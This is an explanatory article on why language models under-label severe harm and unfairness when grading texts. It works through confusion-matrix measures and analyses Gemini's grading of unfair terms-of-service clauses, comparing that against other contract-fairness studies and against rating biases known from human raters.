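# Why language models under-label severe harm and unfairness in classification tasks

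## Grading harm with a language model and reading the errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies, public bodies and researchers now use such models to grade how abusive a comment is, how serious a threat sounds, or whether a contract clause treats a consumer unfairly. The models often recognise that a text is harmful or unfair but understate the degree, giving a moderate label to a text that human experts placed in the most severe category. Under-labelling means assigning a category less often, or rating a case as less severe, than human annotators do. Some models make the opposite error, over-labelling, just as regularly.

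### Texts, severity labels and gold labels

A judgement task of this kind has a text, severity labels that rank how harmful or unfair the text can be, and a gold label, which human annotators assign and which serves as the answer key. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) drew up one such scale in *CLAUDETTE*, marking clauses in the terms of service of 50 online platforms as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair under European consumer law.

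Two clauses on closing accounts show how close the labels "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair" are. Dropbox reserved the right to suspend users who broke its terms, put others at risk or left a free account idle for a year, and Lippi and colleagues marked that clause potentially unfair. Academia.edu reserved the right to end the service and the contract at any time, at its sole discretion and without notice, and they marked that clause clearly unfair. The labels also reflect legal certainty as well as the degree of unfairness. Legally, a clause is certain to be unfair only if a competent court has ruled that it is, and "potentially unfair" also covered clauses that had a good argument against them but no ruling, such as those that bind consumers merely for using a service.

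Annotators who grade insults have less guidance than lawyers, who can point to a statute, and they disagree a great deal. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each labeled by five annotators. All five chose the same severity level for only 4.1% of the comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.19 over the levels mild, moderate and severe. Dataset builders usually keep only the majority label, so a comment with three votes for "moderate" and two for "severe" gets the same gold label as one with five votes for "moderate". A model that answers "severe" on the contested comment is marked wrong, even though two of the five annotators chose that label.

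However, by Bisharat and colleagues' counts, at least four of the five annotators agreed on 45% of the comments with a severe gold label, compared with 22% of those with a mild one. In that corpus, human disagreement is therefore a weaker excuse for errors on severe comments than for errors on mild ones.

The gold level also depends on who rates the harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), but their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. The same model labels could therefore be too low by one rater's standard and too high by another's.

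### How a language model arrives at a label

Developers train a general-purpose language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge corpus, much of it web pages. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example tasks paired with correct answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Those tasks can include abuse detection, as Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025) point out for Flan-T5 in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*. In preference training, developers use judgements of which answers people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a second model to those judgements and then train the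 language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. These judgements are commonly based on safety as well as helpfulness.

A user grades a text by writing a prompt for the model. A zero-shot prompt states the task and the permitted labels without worked examples. For example, Zhang and colleagues pasted in a social-media post, asked "Is this NORMAL, OFFENSIVE, or HATESPEECH?", requested a one-word answer, and took the first token of the reply as the label. A few-shot prompt adds some examples. In *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) gave models the definition of one type of unfair clause, eight examples of it, and the clause to judge, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

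Under the usual settings, the label is the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) directly compared the probabilities of option A (flag the text) and option B (leave it alone). This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model applies the scale as the annotators did, because the probability of the word "severe" depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's training as well as on the text being graded.

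Some replies contain no usable label. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities from reports by the researchers who found them. Under a zero-shot prompt, one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, refused to rate 70 of 240 reports. Its accuracy was 19% when unusable replies were counted as wrong and 35% when they were excluded. How refusals are counted could matter even more in grading harmful speech, because if models refuse the worst texts most often, excluding refusals removes part of the severe class from the test.

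### A worked example

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each gold label, how often the model gave each label. The invented example below uses 300 contract clauses, 100 for each gold label.

| Gold label | Model: clearly fair | Model: potentially unfair | Model: clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fair | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Potentially unfair | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Clearly unfair | 10 | 60 | 30 |
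| Total given by the model | 130 | 133 | 37 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all cases, which is 165 out of 300, or 55%. Recall for a class is the share of cases with that gold label that the model labelled correctly. For the severe class, it is 30%, because the model labelled only 30 of the 100 clearly unfair clauses correctly. It labelled another 60 potentially unfair and 10 fair. The model therefore labelled 90 of the 100 as at least potentially unfair, but graded most of those too low.

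Signed severity error is the model's level minus the gold level, with levels numbered 1 to 3, so a negative result means the model's label was too mild. Feng and colleagues call the same quantity "signed level distance" and treat a miss of two or more levels as high-risk. For the fair clauses, 18 errors of one level and 2 of two levels add up to 22, a mean of +0.22. For the potentially unfair clauses, 40 errors downwards and 5 upwards give a mean of −0.35. For the clearly unfair clauses, 60 errors of one level and 10 of two give a mean of −0.80. Mean absolute error is the average distance regardless of sign. The distances for the three groups, 22, 45 and 80, total 147 levels over 300 clauses, or 0.49.

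The signed averages need care at the ends of the scale, because a model can err only downwards on a clause in the top category and only upwards on one in the bottom category. A program that picked labels at random would average +1, 0 and −1 for the bottom, middle and top categories, so the −0.80 for the top category is weak evidence of leniency by itself. The middle row is more informative because errors there can go in either direction, and 40 of the 45 went down. This helps to distinguish leniency (milder labels along the scale) from central tendency (avoiding both ends).

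Another approach is to compare label counts instead of individual clauses. Zhang and colleagues use relative prediction bias, which is the model's count for a label minus the gold count, divided by the gold count. The model gave "clearly unfair" 37 times and the annotators gave it 100 times, so the bias is (37 − 100) / 100, or −63%. The bias is +33% for the middle label and +30% for "clearly fair".

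A model with a bias of zero assigns the right number of labels but can still assign them to the wrong items. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found that Zephyr-7B labelled 43.0% of a sample of tweets as hate speech, exactly the gold rate, but only because its two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

Kotte therefore reports the two error rates separately. The false benign rate is the share of cases in a harmful class that the model put in a different class, and the false alarm rate is the share of all other cases that the model put in that harmful class. For "clearly unfair" in the invented table, these rates are 70% and 3.5% (7 of 200). The name "false benign" fits a two-label task better than a graded one, because the formula counts the 60 clauses labelled potentially unfair as misses equal to the 10 labelled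 fair.

Macro-F1 also depends on precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct. For "clearly unfair", precision is 30 of 37, or 81%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low; for this label it is 0.44. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, 0.54 in this example. It gives a rare harmful class as much weight as a common harmless one, which is why *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) treats it as a key measure.

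### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a second model makes the reverse of the errors in the invented table. It labels 80 of the 100 clearly unfair clauses correctly but only 30 of the 100 fair ones, and it labels 40 potentially unfair clauses as clearly unfair, where the first model labeled 40 as fair.

| Measure | Original model | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
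| Mean absolute error | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mean signed severity error | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Recall, clearly unfair | 30% | 80% |
| False alarm rate, clearly unfair | 3.5% | 25% |
| Relative bias, clearly unfair | −63% | +30% |

One model under-labels and the other over-labels, yet they have the same accuracy, macro-F1 and mean absolute error. No penalty based only on the distance between two levels can distinguish them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) proposes such a penalty, "Average Severity Error", for grading how badly a later court decision damages a legal precedent. It is a sensible improvement on accuracy because it penalises confusing "invalidated" with "neutral" more than confusing two neighbouring labels. But because it measures only the size of an error, it cannot distinguish an overruled case marked neutral from a neutral case marked overruled.

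Two real models come close to the tie in the invented example. In Hu's comparison, which put seven safety benchmarks into one flag-or-leave format, Google's Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 83% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 85%. Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, but similar accuracy can hide different errors in newer models too.

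Tolerant scoring can overstate a model's performance even more. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests models on posts about suicide, using a scale whose top level is "attempt". One configuration of Google's Gemini was within one level of the correct label in 91% of cases, but it identified only 94 of the 212 "attempt" posts, a recall of 44%. The invented model would score 96% under the same tolerant scoring.

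The example has equal numbers of each gold label, but severe cases are usually scarce. They make up 5.1% of the Instagram comments that Bisharat and colleagues studied, so a model that never answered "severe" could still reach almost 95% accuracy. When labelled data are limited, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests merging rarely used categories before estimating a confusion matrix. This is reasonable for many purposes but awkward here, because the rare category may be the severe one. Panarelli and colleagues also merged potentially and clearly unfair clauses into a single unfair class. With the same merge, the model in the invented table misses 25% of the unfair clauses and wrongly flags 20% of the fair ones. These error rates make the model look mediocre and nearly even-handed, and they hide the 63% shortfall in the top label.

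Publishing the whole confusion matrix, or at least both error rates, shows which way a model errs. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four judge models missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was about fourteen to one under one zero-shot prompt and twenty to one under another. The fourth model, ChatGPT, erred the other way. Readers comparing results across papers should check the sign convention, because it varies. Hu subtracts the miss rate from the false alarm rate, so a positive score means over-flagging, whereas in *Beyond Hate* (2026) a positive error asymmetry means the model misses too much.

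### Why the direction matters

Feng and colleagues argue that when a model's errors in rating software flaws all run in the same direction, they change the order of the queue, whereas random errors make it less precise. The models they tested erred by rating flaws too severely. Every prompting set-up overrated at least 45% of the reports, and minor flaws rose in the queue alongside serious ones.

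In content moderation, grading harm too low and grading it too high hurt different people. When a model grades a post about a suicide attempt one level too low, a moderator working from the top of the list reaches it late or not at all. In *Beyond the Flag*, one configuration of OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error, labeling as "attempt" 69 of 123 posts that belonged in the next category down. Moderators who face that many false emergencies may stop treating the label as urgent. Over-flagging also silences users who did nothing wrong, as Hu notes.

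Consumer protection has a sharper threshold, because under European law an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Lippi and colleagues marked one Dropbox clause as clearly unfair. Read alone, it sent disputes to courts in San Francisco County. A customer in Bologna who reads that such a clause is only "potentially" unfair may reasonably conclude that the point is open and drop a claim. Panarelli and colleagues describe consumer agencies as continuously understaffed. If an agency opens files in order of severity, an under-labelled clause waits behind weaker cases. Over-labelling also makes lawyers spend hours on harmless clauses.

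## Unfair contract terms: the severe label that models rarely gave

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, to grade clauses from website terms of service in four languages as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. With the simplest prompt, the model did not label any of the 209 clauses whose gold label was "clearly unfair" as clearly unfair.

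Two firmer prompts got models to use the severe label again, but mostly on the wrong clauses. Part of the reason is that none of the prompts explained how the annotators separated "potentially" from "clearly" unfair.

### Three prompts, each firmer than the last

Ioannou and colleagues took 300 clauses in each of English, German, Italian and Polish from a multilingual corpus that members of the CLAUDETTE team had built. The basic prompt described the model as a legal document fairness classifier, listed the three labels with the numbers 0, 1 and 2 but no definitions, and asked for only the number.

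The second prompt told the model to judge each clause strictly by its legal implications and impact on consumers, and to ignore tone, phrasing and politeness. The third kept those instructions and added a line about clauses that impose a significant imbalance or limitation. The line began "Do not hesitate to select a strong classification".

Accuracy rose at each step in every language. The penalty in the table is 0 for a correct label, 0.5 for a label one level off and 1 for a label two levels off.

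| Language | Accuracy: basic | Accuracy: second | Accuracy: third | Penalty: basic | Penalty: second | Penalty: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| German | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Italian | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Polish | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Ioannou and colleagues do not report how many errors were off by one level and how many by two, but the split can be calculated from the accuracy and the penalty. For English under the basic prompt, 56% of the clauses were misclassified and the penalty was 0.30. One-level errors have a weight of 0.5 and two-level errors a weight of 1, so about 52% of the clauses were off by one level and 4% by two. The published confusion matrix gives exact counts of 159 one-level errors (53%) and 10 two-level errors (3%). Under the third prompt,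 the counts are 97 and 5. Gemini was therefore seldom off by two levels, but the penalty is the same whether a label is too lenient or too severe, so the direction of the errors can be seen only in the matrices.

### What the confusion matrices contain

The next table adds up the matrices for the four languages. The number of clearly unfair clauses is similar in each (53 in English, 54 in German, 55 in Italian, 47 in Polish), so the four sets are probably mostly the same clauses in translation. If so, the 1,200 judgements provide less evidence than 1,200 independent ones would.

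| Gold label | Prompt | Model: clearly fair | Model: potentially unfair | Model: clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fair (130) | Basic | 64 | 63 | 3 |
| | Second | 55 | 71 | 4 |
| | Third | 51 | 57 | 22 |
| Potentially unfair (861) | Basic | 369 | 486 | 6 |
| | Second | 180 | 672 | 9 |
| | Third | 83 | 673 | 105 |
| Clearly unfair (209) | Basic | 39 | 170 | 0 |
| | Second | 12 | 196 | 1 |
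| | Third | 5 | 162 | 42 |

Under the basic prompt, Gemini used "clearly unfair" nine times in 1,200 answers and was wrong each time. It put most of the clauses that should have received that label in the middle category, and labeled 39 of them "clearly fair". The mean signed severity error on these clauses was −1.19, so Gemini rated them milder on average than random guessing would (−1).

The middle row is better evidence of leniency. Gemini mislabelled 375 potentially unfair clauses, 369 of them as clearly fair. It was therefore too lenient at both boundaries of the scale. In total, it labelled 472 clauses clearly fair, while the annotators gave that label to 130.

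The second prompt helped the model tell potentially unfair clauses from fair ones, but barely helped it tell clearly unfair clauses from potentially unfair ones. The number of potentially unfair clauses that the model called fair fell from 369 to 180. The model used "clearly unfair" 14 times, up from nine, and only one of the 14 was correct, for a clause in German. It now labelled 196 of the 209 clearly unfair clauses "potentially unfair".

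With the third prompt, the model gave the severe label 169 times, compared with 209 in the gold labels. Ioannou and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes overcorrected, but they conclude that the prompt largely corrected the earlier underuse of the label and produced a more balanced distribution.

That is true of the totals, since the shortfall in the severe label shrank from 96% to 19%. But only 42 of the 169 uses were correct, a precision of 25%, and assigning the label at random would have reached 17%. Recall in the severe class was 20%, ranging from 8 of 53 in English to 13 of 47 in Polish. The model also gave the severe label to 12% of the potentially unfair clauses and 17% of the clearly fair ones. The extra line made Gemini use the label far more often, but Gemini was only slightly more likely to give it to clauses the annotators had labeled severe than to other clauses.

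The accuracy figures also look less impressive beside a trivial baseline. A program that answered "potentially unfair" to every clause would score 72%, with a penalty of 0.14, and would beat Gemini in all four languages under all three prompts. Between the first and second prompts, the model's correct answers rose by 178. It gained 186 on potentially unfair clauses and one on clearly unfair clauses, but lost nine on fair ones, so the whole improvement came from using the most common label more often. The next increase, from 728 correct answers to 766, came from the severe class.

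Ioannou and colleagues also find that firmer wording improved accuracy most in English, by a relative 50%, compared with 25% in Polish. Much of that gap arose because Polish had less room for improvement. Under the basic prompt, Gemini called 75 potentially unfair clauses fair in Polish but 100 in English. By the third prompt, accuracy in the four languages differed by no more than five points, and with 300 clauses per language, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

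### Where the gold labels come from

The CLAUDETTE rules assign labels by type of clause, so the annotators did not grade clauses by how bad each one seemed. Lippi and colleagues set out eight types.

| Type of clause | Clearly fair | Potentially unfair | Clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction (which courts hear disputes) | Courts where the consumer lives | – | Courts anywhere else |
| Choice of law | Law of the consumer's country | Any other law | – |
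| Limitation of liability | Confirms liability that the provider cannot exclude | Excludes broad kinds of loss, or limits liability as far as the law permits | Excludes liability for physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence |
| Unilateral change of terms or service | – | Always | – |
| Unilateral termination | – | For stated reasons | At any time, without reason or notice |
| Contract by using the service | – | Always | – |
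| Content removal | – | Under stated conditions | At the provider's full discretion, or without reason or notice |
| Arbitration | Fully optional | All other cases | Outside the consumer's country, or at the arbitrator's discretion instead of by law |

Three of these types (choice of law, unilateral change and contract by using) can never be labelled clearly unfair, however harsh the wording. They make up about a third (375) of the 1,137 clauses that Lippi and colleagues counted by type in their 50 contracts.

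Very similar clauses can therefore get different labels under the rules. The annotators marked Facebook's clause placing disputes under California law as potentially unfair, but Dropbox's clause on San Francisco courts as clearly unfair. They marked Twitter's right to change its services at its discretion as potentially unfair, but Academia.edu's similar right to end its service as clearly unfair.

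The difference comes from case law. The European Court of Justice had ruled in Océano on clauses that send disputes to distant courts, but it had not yet ruled on clauses that allow unilateral changes. The annotators therefore withheld the severe label from unilateral-change clauses, even though the annex to Directive 93/13, the European law on unfair consumer terms, contains examples that support calling them unfair. A new judgment could change the correct label for a clause even if its wording stayed the same.

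Some sentences also have no single right grade. Rovio, the games company, reserved the right to choose between the consumer's home courts and arbitration in Helsinki. Lippi and colleagues marked that sentence clearly fair as a jurisdiction clause and clearly unfair as an arbitration clause. In the Dropbox contract, the sentence on San Francisco, taken on its own, has the severe label. But the next sentence exempts consumers whose own law lets them sue at home, as in the European Union, so a European customer who reads both has little to complain about.

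### Reluctance or misreading

None of the three prompts included these rules, a reference to European law, the type of clause being classified, or an explanation of how "clearly" unfair differed from "potentially" unfair. Someone who had only the prompt might reasonably apply "potentially unfair" to every clause whose effect depends on circumstances, which is most clauses. Gemini may have misread the labels rather than avoided the harshest one.

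The prompts also gave models no reason to judge fairness by European rather than American standards. Panarelli and colleagues point out that American law, unlike European law, generally allows clauses that require arbitration or send disputes to distant courts. A model that applied American standards would call many of these clauses fair.

Comparing the prompts helps to separate the two accounts. Ioannou and colleagues describe all the added wording as more assertive, but the second prompt mainly told the model to judge legal effect and consumer impact, not politeness. That instruction halved the number of potentially unfair clauses labelled fair, which suggests that a good part of the error at the boundary between those two labels came from misunderstanding. It had almost no effect on the severe label. The third prompt added a single line, mostly encouragement, and use of the severe label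 rose twelvefold. A wrong definition alone would not obviously explain so strong a response to encouragement. Something else, such as a learned aversion to harsh words or a low prior for that answer, was suppressing the label.

Reluctance alone doesn't explain the result either. If Gemini had known which clauses were worst and merely held back, encouragement should have moved those clauses up first. Instead, Gemini gave the severe label to 20% of the clearly unfair clauses and 17% of the clearly fair ones. The second figure rests on only 22 cases, but even on a generous reading, Gemini ranked the clauses very differently from the annotators.

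The third prompt may have added to the confusion. Its test of a "significant imbalance" echoes Article 3 of the directive, which uses the phrase to define unfairness in general rather than severe unfairness. A model that followed this test would promote many potentially unfair clauses to the severe label, and Gemini promoted 105.

The evidence suggests that the model both avoided the severe label and misjudged when it applied. The model needed a strong push to use the label, and even then did not reliably place it where the annotators had. Ioannou and colleagues attribute the pattern to web text that avoids accusation and to the model choosing safe answers when uncertain, but they did not test either idea on these clauses. Researchers could test the misreading account directly by putting the rules in the prompt and having the model grade the same clauses again. If the severe label then landed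 mostly where the annotators had placed it, misreading would explain most of the failure.

### When the prompt defines the labels

An older experiment did define its labels. In *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023) sorted sentences from 45 expired commercial contracts into fair, potentially unfair and clearly unfair. The gold labels came from four employees of a vendor company who had experience carrying out contracts. Two of them labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement.

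The labels have the same names as those in CLAUDETTE but different meanings. Here "potentially unfair" means that ambiguous wording creates a risk of breaking the contract by accident, as when a company must keep personal data "sufficiently isolated" without being told what counts as sufficient. "Clearly unfair" means a direct imbalance between the parties' rights or obligations. Because the two labels describe different defects, changing a sentence's label from "clearly unfair" to "potentially unfair" does not necessarily mean rating it as less severe.

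Singhal and colleagues consulted three company lawyers, who did not accept that ambiguity makes a clause unfair, since drafters use it on purpose to keep contracts flexible. The paper's example of a clearly unfair sentence lets a purchaser change its policies at any time and obliges the supplier to comply. But the CLAUDETTE rules put every clause of that type in the middle category.

The test set had 360 sentences, of which 26 were clearly unfair. Singhal and colleagues compared BERT, a small language model commonly used for classification, which they trained on labelled examples, with Vicuna and LLAMA-2, two open models with 13 billion parameters each. They prompted these two models with definitions of the labels and an example of each unfair kind. In the chain-of-thought version, the model reasoned step by step before it answered.

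| System | Precision, clearly unfair | Recall, clearly unfair | F1, clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original training data | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BERT, with generated sentences | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| BERT, with generated sentences and self-training | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna, direct prompt | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna, chain of thought | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LLAMA-2, direct prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
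| LLAMA-2, chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Plain BERT did worst, probably because its training set had only 34 clearly unfair sentences out of 600. Singhal and colleagues had ChatGPT write more of them, which raised the number to 179 and doubled the F1 score. In self-training, BERT then labelled spare sentences itself and learned from the labels it was most confident in. Since BERT was not trained to be tactful, a classifier can evidently fail on the severe class for other reasons.

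But BERT failed in a different way from Gemini. Recall divided by precision gives the number of times a system used a label as a proportion of the gold count. For all seven systems this ratio is between 0.89 and 1.10, or roughly 23 to 29 uses of "clearly unfair" for 26 gold cases. Neither BERT nor the prompted models avoided the label, though BERT put it on the wrong sentences. Vicuna's main weakness was lower on the scale. It labeled many ambiguous sentences fair because it did not treat words such as "adequate" as a problem.

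That modestly supports the misreading account, since models given a definition and an example of the severe label used it about as often as people did. But the contracts, models and label meanings all differ from those in the Gemini test, and classifying one sentence differently changes recall by four points. The published figures are also not fully consistent. Vicuna's recall on the three classes under the direct prompt implies an overall accuracy of about 74%, but Singhal and colleagues give 63%, so the class scores are best treated as approximate.

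### Newer tests that ask only whether a clause is unfair

Two tests from 2025 reused the CLAUDETTE contracts and included criteria in the prompt. Neither had models rate how unfair a clause was, and both found models that flagged too many clauses as unfair.

Panarelli and colleagues compared seven open models with classifiers trained for the task, using an enlarged corpus of 142 contracts. When asked about one type of clause at a time, the general models found most of the unfair clauses but also flagged many others. Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model trained mainly on computer code, reached an average recall of 0.89 across the categories but a macro-F1 of only 0.26. Several models flagged sentences unrelated to any type of unfairness. Smaller models also flagged neutral descriptions, such as a line in Headspace's terms naming the association that would handle an arbitration.

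The definitions may have encouraged this. Under several of them, every clause of the given type counted as potentially unfair, so a model that wrongly thought a sentence belonged to the type had to answer "yes". Panarelli and colleagues got better results when they first asked whether the sentence concerned the topic and only then whether it was unfair. With short examples, the macro-F1 of Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.14 to 0.62, while its recall fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The largest model, Qwen with 32 billion parameters, reached 0.72. The best trained classifier, a version of BERT adapted to legal text, scored 0.78.

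*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models. The prompt told the model to act as a legal expert in consumer rights and listed signs of unfairness, such as limits on the provider's liability or terms that bind users merely because they used the service. Recall ranged from 89% to 92% and precision from 29% to 43%. These percentages are exact enough to work out the underlying counts. Of 942 clauses, 103 were unfair. GPT-4o missed 11 of the unfair clauses and wrongly flagged 222 fair ones. The best of the five, o3-mini, missed 9 and wrongly flagged 126.

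The precision was low largely because few clauses in that test were unfair. Juttu and colleagues compare it with the 89% precision of a trained BERT classifier, but BERT's accuracy, precision and recall were all about 89%, which is possible only if roughly half of its test clauses were unfair. With that share of unfair clauses, o3-mini's error rates would give a precision of about 86%. The models did over-label, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

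If the two unfair labels in the Gemini experiment are merged, its results can stand next to these.

| Model and prompt | Unfair clauses called fair | Fair clauses called unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | 38% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, second prompt | 18% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, third prompt | 8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 28% |
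| o3-mini | 9% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 20% |

The results in the right-hand column are not directly comparable because the tests used different kinds of fair clause. In the test by Juttu and colleagues, a fair clause was usually an ordinary sentence, such as advice to check the latest call rates. In the Gemini test, it was a clause on a sensitive subject that treated the consumer properly, which is harder to recognise as fair.

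With its third prompt, Gemini recognised 92% of the unfair clauses as at least potentially unfair, doing as well as any of the OpenAI models, but it gave the correct top label to only 20% of the worst ones. A model can therefore detect most unfair clauses and still rarely use the most severe label, so the OpenAI models' yes-or-no results don't show how those models would grade severity. Ioannou and colleagues also had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised accuracy on English multiple-choice law exam questions from 48% to 74%, but they ran the terms-of-service test only on its predecessor.

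## Leniency, middle-of-the-scale scoring and neutrality told apart

A model can assign too few severe labels, as Gemini did on the terms-of-service clauses, because of any of several rating errors or plain inaccuracy. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from the rest of the scale.

### Two errors first described in human raters

Psychologists named two of these errors, leniency and middle-of-the-scale scoring, while studying how people rate other people. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace both to 1922, when Kingsbury described raters who mark high or low and raters who fear making distinctions. Kneeland used the word "lenient" in 1929 for raters whose marks sat well above the midpoint, and Ford added "severe" in 1931 for those at the low end. A lenient mark is high on a scale of job performance but low on a scale of harm.

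Leniency is a one-sided error in which the rater gives milder labels than the gold labels. In a confusion matrix with gold labels as rows and the mildest predicted label on the left, errors cluster to the left of the diagonal in every row except the mildest, where no milder label exists.

Psychologists usually had no gold labels, so they often compared a rater's average mark with the midpoint of the scale. Saal and colleagues object that this assumes the average employee deserves a midpoint mark, when employers try to hire and train people who deserve a higher one. A high average can come from a generous rater or from good employees. Similarly, a model may label most posts harmless because most of them are harmless.

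Leniency is hard to diagnose when it depends on the content. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and several models score picture captions from 0 to 100. Each caption contained one of four kinds of deliberate mistake. When the raters could see the picture, GPT-4o scored captions with the wrong clothing colour about 15 points higher than people did, but those with the wrong age about 7 points lower. When a correct caption replaced the picture, GPT-4o scored all four kinds of mistake at least 27 points higher than people did. An overall leniency figure for GPT-4o would therefore depend on which mistakes the test contained and whether the raters saw the picture or a correct caption.

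A rater who shows central tendency avoids both ends of the scale, labeling mild cases too high and severe cases too low, so the middle column of the matrix gets too many cases. Saal and colleagues use the term only for labels that cluster around the midpoint of the scale, and call clustering around any other point restriction of range.

The bias in one set of human nurses' ratings is hard to classify. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses' ratings of 1,505 children with a physician's, on an urgency scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (non-urgent). The nurses gave a 4 to 276 of the 572 children the physician rated 5, and to 285 of the 451 the physician rated 3. They also rated 81 of the physician's 129 level-2 children as less urgent than the physician did. The nurses look lenient if we consider only the level-2 children,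 and too strict if we consider only the level-5 children. Their ratings clustered around level 4, which is milder than the middle of the scale, so "restriction of range" describes them better than "central tendency".

An analyst needs a measure of level, such as the average label, and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, to tell these patterns apart. Both can mislead when the data pool several raters. If half the raters mark high and half mark low, the average lands near the midpoint although every rater is biased. Averaging over several language models can hide opposite errors in the same way. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. In a study that Saal and colleagues describe, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two different forms. One form looked less lenient by the average mark and the other by the skewness of the marks.

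### Why any imperfect rater looks mild at the top

Because errors on the most severe cases can only go down, even a rater with no leaning looks milder there with every extra error.

The table below uses invented data to compare three raters who each grade 500 cases, 100 at each of five levels, with 5 the most severe. The noisy rater grades 20% of cases one level too high and another 20% one level too low, except that the label stays correct when the error would go past either end of the scale. The lenient rater grades 40% of the cases at levels 2 to 5 one level too low. The central-tendency rater moves 40% of the cases at levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 one level towards the middle. All three have an accuracy of 68% and a mean absolute error of 0.32.

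| Measure | Noisy, no leaning | Lenient | Central tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error, level 1 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Mean signed error, level 2 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Mean signed error, level 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Mean signed error, level 4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mean signed error, level 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Uses of level 5 (gold: 100) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of those uses that are correct | 80% | 100% | 100% |
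| Average label (gold: 3.00) | 3.00 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| Standard deviation (gold: 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.17 |

All three raters look too mild at level 5, and the lenient and central-tendency raters look exactly alike there. They differ on mild cases, which the central-tendency rater overrates and the lenient rater does not. The spread of ratings also helps distinguish them, because it shrinks noticeably only for the central-tendency rater, who avoids both ends of the scale.

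The noisy rater has higher recall at the ends of the scale (80%) than in between (60%), because a slip past the end still gives the end label. Random slips therefore don't explain why a model would do worse at the ends than in the middle. A rater who recognises severe cases but holds back will have high precision for the top label, using it rarely but almost always correctly.

Real raters combine noise with bias, so it also helps to compare the model with a rater of about the same accuracy. If both put severe cases too low equally often, the cases are probably just hard to grade. Annotators also put some cases in the top gold category by mistake, and a model that grades those cases correctly will look too lenient.

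A task with only two labels, such as Kotte's audit of hateful tweets, has no middle and so cannot show central tendency at all.

### Neutral labels, hedged wording and refusal

Neutrality bias means choosing a neutral or no-position label for a text that takes a side. Labels such as pro-Russian, neutral and pro-Ukrainian are positions, not degrees of harm, so a signed severity error does not apply to them. In a confusion matrix, the bias appears as texts from both sides' rows counted in the neutral column.

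Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, describe this pattern in more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral, but a close reading with subject experts found that most were pro-Russian.

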